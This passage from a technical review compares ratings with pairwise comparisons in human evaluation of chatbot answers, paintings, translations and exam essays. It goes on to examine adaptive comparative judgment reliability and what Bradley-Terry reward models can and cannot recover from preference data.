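| A better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45 percent of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14 percent. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

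Ordinary disagreement between people may account for much of the rest, because the ratings and comparisons came from different people. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the combined comparisons of three others and found 62.7 percent agreement. They gave full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the table above the same way gives 63.1 percent agreement between ratings and comparisons. Ratings therefore matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched those of other people.

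The match is imperfect evidence, because combining three people's judgments on both sides should reduce noise and raise agreement, and a real difference between the formats could have offset that gain. But these judgments were very noisy to begin with. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and wins would score 56 percent under this rule, not far below either result. Pairs for which the formats produced different winners also tended to be closer in quality, with ratings that differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 for pairs on which the formats agreed.

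Bansal and colleagues believe that people also pay attention to different things when comparing answers than when rating them. In one example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. Answer A was dull and broke some of them. Answer B told a longer story, broke more rules and gave away the solution. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose B, and one called A "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated the answers gave A about a 4 and B about a 2, mostly because of the broken rules.

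The example is plausible, since a rater who sees only one answer has little to check it against except the instructions. But the overall pattern is unclear, because the paper's abstract describes raters as favoring denser answers and comparers as favoring accuracy, which is nearly the reverse of what happened in the example.

In a further test, people rated both answers in a pair side by side, and the winners differed from those based on separate ratings in 58 percent of cases. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing answers together changes the judgment. They may be right, but to show this they would also need to know how often two rounds of separate ratings disagree. A study could settle the question by having the same people judge the same answers twice in each format and checking whether they contradict themselves more often between formats than within one.

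### What a user sees

Chatbot users usually get one answer to a question, so judging answers separately is closer to their experience. The choice between separate and comparative judgments could matter for training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, they generated 64 answers and kept the one each reward model scored highest. People then compared these answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

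When people compared answers directly, choosing answers with the ratings-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 5.3 points, and choosing them with the comparison-trained model raised it by 11.2. When people rated each answer separately, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, a difference well within chance. Most of the extra benefit of training on comparisons therefore disappeared when people judged one answer at a time. It may have been too small for the ratings to detect, because ratings produce more ties. It may also have come partly from features that people notice only when they see answers side by side.

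However, users don't always notice the qualities they want in an answer. Suppose one answer says that cooked rice keeps for four days in the refrigerator and another says two weeks. Someone who sees only the second answer may find it clear and helpful, but a labeler who sees both will notice the conflict and can look up the correct figure. Comparison is therefore likely to serve users better on factual accuracy, which they care about but often can't judge. If both answers say two weeks, though, comparing them won't reveal the error.

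Tone, length and layout matter mostly through the impression they make on a reader who sees only one answer, and a difference that appears only side by side may not matter to that reader at all. Labelers who rate a long batch of answers don't reproduce this impression exactly either, because they remember earlier answers and partly compare against them. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum.

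## How large is the advantage when effort is equal?

An expert who rates 50 paintings makes 50 judgments, but one who compares them in pairs may make hundreds, which a statistical model then combines into one score per painting. The scores from comparisons could be more reliable for three reasons. Each comparison may be more reliable than a rating. Comparisons may be quicker, so people can make more of them in an hour. Or the scores may pool more judgments from more people, which would improve ratings just as well. Many studies that favor comparisons include this pooling effect in the advantage they report.

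### Is a single comparison a better judgment?

In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, the same experts rated and compared the same paintings. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting worked in three panels of five. Each panel judged 50 paintings of one kind, such as landscapes, on five dimensions, including brush technique and composition. The experts first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and could look at reference paintings that showed what each score meant. After two days' rest, they compared the paintings in 612 pairs, about half of all possible pairs, with ties allowed.

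To compare the formats on equal terms, the researchers converted each expert's ratings into results for the same 612 pairs, counting the higher-rated painting as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

| Agreement among the five experts on a pair | Direct comparisons | Results derived from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.373 | 0.309 |
| All five agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |

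Each expert's severity cancels in both columns, so the gain of 0.06 in alpha must come from something else. The experts already knew the paintings when they began comparing them, which may explain part of the gain. The five-point scale may also have hidden slight preferences, as rounding may have done for the circles in Section 5, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations in three ways. In the first, translators saw one translation at a time and marked each error with its type and severity, which the researchers converted into a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they marked no errors and only said whether one translation was better than the other,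 much better, or about the same. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers reduced every result to a win or a tie before measuring agreement.

| Krippendorff's alpha | One translation at a time | Errors marked side by side | Plain ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |

Plain ranking, the format closest to what chatbot labelers do, barely improved on scoring translations separately. The one large gain came when translators still scored each translation by its errors but could see another one next to it. The gain came from seeing the second translation rather than from answering a simpler question.

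A likely reason is that seeing both translations helped translators mark errors more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same error in the same passage, translators marked it consistently 27 percent of the time when they saw one translation at a time, and 68 percent when they saw the two side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 percent. Plain ranking lacks this benefit, and Song and colleagues suggest that it is also harder in one respect, because the translator has to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once. All the alphas are low partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

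Gill and Bramley (2008), in *How accurate are examiners’ judgments of script quality?*, gave experienced examiners pairs of papers from A-levels, the exams English students take at about 18, with all the marks removed. The examiners graded each paper and said which of the pair was better. Their grades matched the original ones 39 percent of the time in history and 25 percent in physics. They put 66 percent of history pairs and 78 percent of physics pairs in the same order as the original marks.

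These percentages exaggerate the difference, because guessing gets half the pairs right but far fewer of the grades. A fairer test would order each pair by the two grades the examiner gave. One physics examiner got only 6 percent of the grades right but 87 percent of the pairs. Examiners tended to grade too low, especially in physics. An examiner who was equally severe on all the work would get the grades wrong but still order the pairs correctly.

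In history, however, the comparisons did not keep getting more accurate as the gap in marks widened, as they should have. Examiners ordered 44 percent of pairs correctly when the papers were two marks apart and 75 percent at four marks, but the figure then fell steadily to 60 percent at twelve marks. Gill and Bramley could not explain the drop.

Language models acting as judges can also agree more when they compare. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two models judge the stance of replies to people seeking advice, meaning how comforting or challenging a reply was and how far it supported the person's own realistic choice. The two models' judgments correlated at 0.36 when they scored replies separately, and at 0.71 when they compared each reply with one a human had written to the same person. Each comparison was averaged over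 both orders of presentation, which may explain part of the increase, but averaging two separate scores would raise 0.36 only to about 0.53. For the quality of the advice, separate scores already correlated at 0.59 among replies from one chatbot and at 0.78 between chatbots, so there was less room for improvement, and these figures don't show whether comparing would have helped.

### Comparative judgment as quick multiple marking

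In exam research, "comparative judgment" means a method in which several examiners compare essays in pairs and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. Its supporters present it as an alternative to marking, in which one examiner usually gives each essay a number. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, suspected that the method works mainly because it collects many judgments of each essay and adjusts for differences between examiners, both of which an exam board could do with marks.

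Benton and Gallacher used 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that students in England take at 16. One group of 17 examiners had marked every essay out of 40, and another group of 16 had compared the essays in random pairs. The researchers checked how well each set of scores predicted the same students' marks for English coursework and English literature.

They also rebuilt the comparisons from the marks. For example, if the tenth judge had compared essays 108 and 20, they looked up the marks that the tenth marker, a different person, had given those essays, and recorded a win for the essay with the higher mark. They did this for every comparison and fitted the same kind of model to the results.

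| How the essay got its score | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, standardized | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, standardized | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
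| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Real comparisons predicted the students' other results better than a single mark did, but standardizing each examiner's marks removed a third of that advantage for coursework and half for literature. The real comparisons predicted those results no better than the rebuilt ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that there is "nothing magical" about placing two essays next to each other. With only about 120 students, the study could have missed a small benefit, but not a large one.

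The result favors comparisons more than this conclusion suggests, because comparing is faster than marking. Rebuilding one comparison from marks requires two marks, which take about 14 minutes in total, while a direct comparison took three and a half. Examiners who compared essays directly therefore ordered them about as well as marking did, in a quarter of the time.

However, the rebuilt comparisons discarded most of the information that the extra examiners' marks added. Each essay's rebuilt score drew on about 13 marks but kept only whether each one was higher or lower than another essay's. That score predicted the other results about as well as two standardized marks did, while an average of 17 marks predicted them far better.

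For an exam board with a fixed budget, two standardized marks were the better choice in this study. They took 14 minutes per essay and predicted slightly better than comparisons that took 23.5 minutes. These timings are only roughly comparable, because software recorded the time spent on comparisons, while the seven minutes per mark is an estimate from a questionnaire in which examiners recalled how long they had spent on two questions together. Benton and Gallacher also tested only the full set of comparisons, and a smaller set might have predicted nearly as well.

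*Rank ordering versus marking*, a study by Holmes, Black and Morin at Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used 60 answers to each of three history questions. For each question, 12 to 15 examiners ranked all 60 answers, using six or seven sample answers as reference points, and also compared random pairs on a computer. Marks came from a parallel study with six to eight examiners per question, about half of whom also did the ranking and comparing.

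Ranking did not make individual examiners more consistent. Their average correlation with the principal examiner, who sets the standard for the question, was 0.59 for rankings and 0.57 for marks. The correlation between pairs of examiners was 0.52 for rankings and 0.53 for marks. These are rank correlations, so an examiner's severity doesn't affect them. Many of the examiners who ranked the answers had less experience of the question than those who marked them, which may have made the rankings less consistent.

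For one question, the researchers then repeatedly drew random subsets of the comparisons to find how few were needed to match marking. About 4.2 comparisons per answer predicted students' marks on another history paper as well as a single mark did, and 5 comparisons predicted them as well as two marks did. Each comparison took five minutes on average and covered two answers, so 5 comparisons per answer took 12.5 minutes. Holmes and colleagues estimated that two marks take up to 30 minutes, so comparing appears to be more than twice as efficient.

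But they did not time the marking. They assumed that it took about as long as ranking, or 15 minutes per answer. Comparing is faster than double marking only if one mark takes more than 6.25 minutes. Benton and Gallacher estimated seven minutes for their essays, and at that speed the two methods would take nearly the same time. The statistical model was also close to failing with so few comparisons, so an exam board would need to collect more to be safe.

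### What the same hours would buy

In the painting study, the experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 on comparisons, because they made far more comparisons. One comparison took roughly as long as one rating. Their median times ranged from 12 to 46 seconds for a painting and from 21 to 28 seconds for a pair, with all five dimensions included.

The study's headline result is that experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement within a panel, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons produced closer agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of panel and dimension. But each expert made 612 comparisons and only 50 ratings per dimension, so each painting's place in an expert's ranking came from about 24 comparisons in one format and a single rating in the other.

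Zhao and colleagues ran two controls and concluded that the advantage comes from the format itself. The first, shown in the table of pairs above, equalizes the number of results but not the work, since 50 ratings produce all 612 derived results. The second equalizes the number of experts. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from the whole panel's comparisons, while the corresponding correlation for one expert's ratings was 0.79. With three experts, the correlations were 0.95 for comparisons and 0.91 for ratings. Neither control equalizes time, since an expert needed about seven hours for the comparisons and half an hour for the ratings.

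The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. A panel of nine experts who rate would therefore produce average scores about as reliable as those of five who compare, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. The nine would need roughly 4 hours in total to judge one set of 50 paintings, and the five would need 36. The estimate assumes that a company can find four more experts with similar taste, which may be harder than paying the original five for longer.

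But the study doesn't show that ratings are a better use of time either, because the experts made many more comparisons than a ranking needs. In the 7 hours they spent on ratings, they could have made about 600 comparisons, or 8 per painting. That is not far below the 10 per item that *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) found generally sufficient across 101 sets of comparisons from earlier research. Nobody has reported how a ranking from 8 comparisons per painting would do against the five ratings that each painting received, though the painting data could be used to find out.

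Some formats get more comparisons out of each reading. In best-worst scaling, people see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If someone picks B as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, those two choices settle five of the six pairs, all but A versus C. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared this method with ratings on words and short phrases, which people judged by how positive or negative they were. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling gave more reliable scores. Equal numbers of annotations don't mean equal effort, though, because a person has to read four phrases to make the two choices and only one to give a rating. The extra reading is trivial for short phrases, but would take up most of the time for four long chatbot answers.

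In these studies, the act of comparing adds little reliability by itself. Direct comparison raised alpha by 0.06 for paintings and by 0.02 or less for translations, and it had no detectable benefit for essays. Comparison is faster than marking against a detailed scheme, and plain ranking took about a third less time than marking every error in a translation. But comparison is not faster than quick ratings, as the timings by Shah and colleagues in Section 5 also suggest. Pooling explains most of the remaining advantage, including most of the gap between comparative judgment and a single mark.

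Benton and Gallacher suggest a test to separate the effect of speed from the effect of format. Examiners would give each essay a quick score from 1 to 10, and a statistical model would adjust for how each examiner uses the scale. Companies that collect ratings of chatbot answers already do the first step, the quick scoring.

### How far to trust a reliability of 0.95

Supporters of comparative judgment often cite reliabilities above 0.9, which few methods of marking essays can match. The figure they cite is usually scale separation reliability. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, describe it as the proportion of "true" variance in the estimated scores:

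scale separation reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error of the scores / variance of the scores)

Reliability is close to 1 when the scores are spread widely compared with the uncertainty in each one. In a trial reported in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021), 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of design work. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.98 and an average uncertainty of 0.67, which gives a reliability of 1 − (0.67 / 2.98)², or 0.95.

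Scale separation reliability describes pooled scores, so comparing it with the agreement between two individual markers is misleading. In the Ofqual study, scale separation reliability was about 0.88, and the correlation between two markers was 0.53. But if the marks of seven markers correlate at 0.53 with one another, their average has a reliability of about 0.89, so the difference disappears when both figures describe pooled judgments.

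A more serious problem arises when software chooses the pairs. In adaptive comparative judgment, the software uses earlier results to pair items of similar quality. This is sensible because obvious comparisons carry little information (see Section 1). If p is the probability that one item wins, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. For the first four rounds, the system Kimbell describes paired portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in a chess tournament. It then aimed for pairs with 2 to 1 odds, which provide about 90 percent of the maximum information.

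Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability. Suppose that 16 essays are equally good and judges pick winners by tossing a coin. The first round produces eight winners and eight losers, and in the second round each essay meets only essays with the same record. Only the eight first-round results connect the two groups, and the first group won all of them. Under random pairing, essays from the two groups would soon meet again, and about half of those results would go the other way. Adaptive pairing delays that correction, so the model treats early luck as a difference in quality and spreads the scores too far apart. The spread is in the denominator of the formula, so the reliability rises. Bramley and Wheadon found in simulations that adaptive pairing can produce values above 0.8 from random data.

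The same thing happened with real essays. Bramley and Vitello had one panel of examiners compare the 150 GCSE essays in adaptive pairs and another compare them in random pairs. Benton and Gallacher report a scale separation reliability of 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random ones. Scores that much more precise should have predicted the students' other results better, but the adaptive scores predicted them slightly worse, with correlations of 0.51 for coursework and 0.58 for literature, against 0.57 and 0.61 for the random scores.

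This casts doubt on some of the most impressive results in the field. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays, but Holmes and colleagues note that the scores correlated at only 0.63 with ordinary marks. Unreliable marking could explain much of that gap, but it can't explain a similar gap in a study for the International Baccalaureate that Kimbell describes. Two panels of judges compared the same essays with adaptive pairing, and the reliability was 0.95. If both panels had measured the same quality that precisely, their scores would have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was 0.64. The panels agreed more closely in two studies of mathematics, which had reliabilities of around 0.9 and correlations between panels of 0.86 and 0.87.

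The developers accepted the criticism. Their own simulations confirmed that adaptive pairing inflates reliability, especially in the first ten rounds and when judges are inconsistent. They now advise a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 units on the Bradley-Terry scale between the estimated scores of the two items in a pair, instead of the original 0.67. They recommend at least 15 rounds of judging with the smaller gap or 12 with the larger. Tom Bramley, whose work had prompted the change, told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 with 15 rounds was sensible, but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

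His question is reasonable, because the larger gap sacrifices much of the efficiency that adaptive pairing was meant to provide. At a gap of 1.5, the stronger item wins 82 percent of the time, and the comparison provides 60 percent of the maximum information. At 2.5, it provides 28 percent. Bramley thought 1.9 was a realistic standard deviation for item quality. If quality is normally distributed with that spread, random pairs provide about half the maximum on average, so adaptive pairing is only slightly more efficient than random pairing at the smaller gap and is less efficient at the larger one. Adaptive pairing would help much more if the items differed widely. With a standard deviation of 6.6, which the developers associate with expert judges, random pairs provide only about 17 percent of the maximum.

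*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that current statistical corrections, which pull extreme scores toward the middle, do not fix the bias that adaptive pairing and tournament-style schedules introduce.

Scale separation reliability is still useful. From their 101 data sets, Kinnear and colleagues conclude that it is a good stand-in for agreement between judges if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They recommend collecting 10 comparisons per item, whereas *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* (2022) recommends 41, based on simulations, although that figure depends partly on the number of items and how much they vary.

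### Using ratings to fix the scale

Even a perfectly reliable ranking doesn't show whether the best painting deserves a 5 or a 3. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order from the comparisons and the scale from the ratings.

They first chose a few paintings as anchors for each panel and dimension. For each of the ratings 2, 3 and 4, they took up to two paintings rated close to it, choosing those on which the five experts disagreed least. They left out 1 and 5 because ratings can't go beyond the ends of the scale. Each panel and dimension had three to six anchors.

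Next, they estimated the quality of every painting with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, and an unexpected result shifts more points than an expected one. In their version, a painting that beat an equally rated one gained 16 points. After each full pass through the pairs, the researchers moved every anchor 15 percent of the way back toward the position that matched its average rating. They made 150 passes, with smaller adjustments each time.

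Finally, they converted the results to the five-point scale:

score = 1 + 4·σ(a·q + b)

Here q is a painting's estimated quality and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the score between 1 and 5. The researchers fitted a and b to the anchors from all panels and dimensions together.

As a check, they repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.995. Their scores differed by 0.16 points on average with the anchors and by 0.28 without them, so the anchors matter much more for the scores than for the order. Both methods used the same anchors and conversion formula, so their agreement shows that the choice of model makes little difference but isn't evidence that the scores are right.

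The scale also rests on very few ratings. For each panel and dimension, the ratings of at most six paintings connect hundreds of comparisons to the numbers from 1 to 5, and scores below 2 or above 4 depend on the shape of the logistic curve. The experts used the scale very differently, with average ratings from 2.30 to 3.65. Choosing paintings on which a panel agreed reduces this problem within the panel. But each kind of painting had its own panel, and no expert compared a landscape with a figure painting. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the two panels meant the same thing by a 4, so we can't tell whether a landscape that scores 4 is as good as a figure painting that scores 4.

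## What does a set of comparisons leave undetermined?

In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues had to take their scale from ratings, because many different sets of scores fit the same comparisons equally well. More comparisons of the same kind don't always rule out any of those sets, since they may all predict the new results too. How much remains undetermined depends on which items people compare and on what an analyst assumes about the mistakes people make.

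### Level, size and links between prompts

The Bradley-Terry model makes the same prediction about two answers on storing cooked rice whether their latent qualities are 9 and 8 or 2 and 1. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, analysts fix the overall level of the scores by convention. Fang and colleagues describe two common conventions, making the scores sum to zero and setting one item's score to zero. Under the first, a batch of dangerous answers and a batch of excellent ones both average zero.

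Comparisons made without error also discard the size of differences. A labeler who always picks the better answer makes the same choices among A, B and C whether their qualities are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. Any other values in the same order would produce the same choices. The order is enough to pick the best answer, but not to choose between a chatbot that always gives B and one that gives A half the time and C half the time. The two chatbots have the same average quality under the first set of values, but under the second set the one that alternates between A and C has an average about 25 times as high.

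In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave different kinds of data unchanged, assuming unlimited data. They considered people comparing sequences of actions, where the rewards within a sequence add up. Error-free comparisons give the order of the sequences. That order sometimes also narrows down the individual rewards, but it never fixes their overall scale.

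A third loss occurs when the comparisons don't link all the items. If people compare rice answers only with other rice answers and poems only with other poems, adding 10 to the quality of every rice answer changes none of the results. Shah and colleagues note that an analyst can place all the items on one scale only if chains of comparisons connect them. The scores in each unconnected group can be shifted by a separate constant, and in most data for reward models each prompt is a separate group. If the comparisons are also free of error, an analyst can stretch each prompt's scale separately, so the data don't show whether a better rice answer matters more than a better poem.

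### Reading size from disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model recovers size from mistakes. Turning its formula around gives

q(A) − q(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfect ones. A labeler who never errs picks the better answer every time, whether the gap is 1 or 3. A labeler who errs as the model assumes picks it 73 percent of the time in one case and 95 percent in the other.

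This works only if the noise has the assumed shape. The table shows how many times larger one gap is than the gap that produces a 60 percent win rate, under three assumptions about the noise.

| Shape of the noise | Gap at a 75% win rate | Gap at a 99% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone) | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 2.7 times | 11 times |
| Cauchy, in which extreme errors are common | 3.1 times | 98 times |

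The shape of the curve relating score gaps to win rates hardly matters for close pairs, but it can matter a great deal for lopsided ones. Occasional carelessness by labelers has a similar effect. If A wins 94 percent of comparisons, the plain model gives a gap of 2.8. If labelers answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same win rate implies a gap of 4.5.

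Analysts can estimate the curve that turns score differences into win rates instead of assuming its shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes a method that alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the curve, requiring only that the curve never falls. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that unlimited and sufficiently varied comparisons determine the rewards except for one free constant per prompt and one overall scale.

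This is possible because differences add up. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, the two gaps are equal, so A's win rate against C is the win rate for a gap twice that size. Repeating this with many gaps gives the whole curve relating gap size to win rate. The argument requires prompts with at least three answers and a single curve that holds for every prompt.

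That second condition is doubtful, because some differences are easier to judge than others. Suppose 95 percent of labelers pick a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one, but only 70 percent recognize the sounder of two pieces of medical advice. The differences in Bradley-Terry score are 2.9 and 0.85, so the spelling correction counts for more than three times as much as the better medical advice. The win rates measure how easily people see each difference, and nothing in the comparisons shows how much that difference matters.

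Whitfill and Slocum offer weak evidence that the noise in judgments isn't logistic. For each of more than 25,000 pairs of answers, labelers said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. The evidence is weak because it pools pairs with very different gaps between the answers, while the logistic model describes how judgments of a single pair vary.

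### Lopsided pairs and single labels

If A wins 99 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is ln(99), or 4.6. With 98 wins it is 3.9, so a single careless answer can move the estimate by 0.7. Near an even split, one answer moves it by only 0.04. If A wins all 100, there is no finite estimate, because a larger difference always fits the data a little better.

Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which dates from 1957. The estimates are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that beat one in the other. When the data don't meet this condition, analysts add a penalty for large scores or a prior assumption about them. A simple version adds half an imaginary win to each side, which turns 100 to 0 into 100.5 to 0.5 and gives a difference of 5.3. Adding a whole win to each side gives 4.6. The labelers' judgments show only that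 the gap is large, so the exact figure depends on the correction the analyst chooses. If the spelling pair and the medical pair from Section 1 both end at 100 to 0, any such correction gives them the same difference.

Comparing answers that are closer in quality avoids the problem. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) recommends this because a small error in the win rate becomes a large error in the reward difference when one answer wins almost every time. An error of one percentage point shifts the difference by 0.04 at a 50 percent win rate and by about 1 at 99 percent. An analyst can measure a large gap by adding up smaller ones, if someone has written answers of intermediate quality.

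Most preference datasets compare any given pair of answers at most once. A single label gives a record of 1 to 0, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would prefer one answer to the other. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. Its data covered 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, with an average of over 26,000 involving each chatbot. A typical dataset for a reward model has half as many comparisons as answers. Estimating a separate score for each of N answers from random pairs requires the number of comparisons to grow at least in proportion to N·log(N).

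### Disagreement that isn't closeness

In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split between two answers means they are equally good. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that the same split fits three different situations. Everyone might be choosing at random, half the people might always prefer A and the other half B, or everyone might consider the answers tied but have to pick one. If each label is anonymous and allows only two choices, no amount of data can distinguish these situations. Even a 60 to 40 split for A is compatible with 80 percent of people having no preference, if the other 20 percent all favor A.

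Asking the same people twice can show whether their disagreement is noise or reflects lasting differences between them. When people split 60-40 on a pair, two different people disagree 48 percent of the time whatever the cause. If individuals also contradict themselves 48 percent of the time, the disagreement is noise, whereas if they never contradict themselves, it reflects lasting differences. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures the lasting part exactly, but only if the second answer doesn't depend on memory of the first. Repeated questions still can't distinguish random choice from a forced choice between options a person considers tied. Separating those requires letting people decline to choose.

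Lasting differences between users can make the estimate badly misleading. Suppose 60 percent of users slightly prefer A, 40 percent strongly prefer B, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A wins 60 percent of comparisons, so the model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the slight preference is worth 1 and the strong one 10, B is better by 3.4 on average. Asking everyone twice would reveal the two groups, but not that one has the stronger preference.

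If individuals also make mistakes, some of the lost information comes back. Suppose each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, and the larger group prefers A by 0.5 while the smaller group prefers B by 5. The larger group then picks A only 62 percent of the time, and A's overall win rate falls to 38 percent. A single model fitted to all the comparisons now correctly ranks B higher, but by 0.51 instead of the true average of 1.7. With preferences of 2 and 10, it ranks A higher by 0.11, although B is better by 2.8 on average.

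In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe a reward model trained on many people's comparisons as the taste of a "mythical user", the one person who would best explain everybody's choices. Many repeated comparisons from one real user would recover that user's values up to a constant, but single comparisons from many users don't determine their average values, because the logistic curve that converts differences in value into win rates flattens as preferences grow stronger. No method can therefore always find the answer with the highest average value from such data.

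Analysts can also fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each of several hidden groups. According to Fang and colleagues, analysts can almost always recover two groups if people compare every pair among at least five items. Data with two answers per prompt fall far short of this requirement.

Graded answers would reveal some of these differences. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abortion policy and a traffic policy that both have 60 percent approval. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion would cluster at the extremes and opinions on traffic near the middle. The researchers found that several major projects collected graded preferences between chatbot answers, but lost some of that detail by reducing them to two or three categories before training.

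### What a reward model can fill in

A neural reward model computes every reward from the text with the same parameters, rather than estimating a separate score for each answer, so it can combine evidence from similar pairs. Suppose 1,000 prompts ask how to store different foods, and each has one pair of answers that differ mainly in whether they explain how to cool the food. If labelers pick the answer with cooling instructions 730 times, the model can learn that the instructions add about 1 to the reward, even though each pair has only one label.

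This is a good reply to the objection about single labels, and Sun and colleagues prove a version of it. They assume that the model works from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and that the true reward varies smoothly with those numbers. Under these assumptions, the network's predicted win rates approach the true ones as the data grow. Its reward differences also approach the true ones over much of the range of possible texts. The guarantee is weaker for pairs in which one text almost always wins, and it improves more slowly with added data when the embedding is longer.

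Sharing parameters also works only where the training pairs cover the relevant distinctions. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested them all on general-purpose questions from one of the four. Models trained on that same dataset picked the better answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 74 and 75 percent for the two datasets that emphasize safety and 78 percent for the remaining one. The better answer was the one that another reward model scored higher, and the test covered only the order of the answers, not the size of the differences.

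A network can infer many rates from comparisons, but not whether sound medical advice matters more than correct spelling when people are almost unanimous about both. The level of reward is also undetermined, because the training loss depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. A trained network gives definite rewards to a poem and to advice about rice, but the offset between them comes from the network's design and training procedure, not from labelers. Comparisons across prompts would supply the missing evidence, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. But a labeler would then have to decide whether a poem is better as a poem than the rice advice is as advice, and Section 4 gave reasons to doubt that people have a common scale for such judgments.

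Sun and colleagues also argue that the sizes may not be needed, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. This is true of a system that generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is not true of the usual form of reinforcement learning, which penalizes a chatbot for moving away from its original behavior. With the standard penalty, as Kallus sets out, the best achievable probability of each answer is proportional to

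original probability · e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a reward difference of 1 makes the chatbot give the better answer 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 3 makes it 95 percent. Each prompt's free constant cancels out of this formula, but stretching some differences more than others changes how the chatbot behaves.

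### What training recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues proved that when no set of scores can reproduce people's choices, training with unlimited data finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the real ones. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight, so the scores depend on which pairs a company collects.

The choice of which pairs to compare can change which answer the model scores higher. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses accordingly. If labelers compare only A and B, the model scores A 0.41 above B, as before. If they compare all three pairs equally often, it scores B about 0.3 above A, even though people's preferences are the same.

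| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

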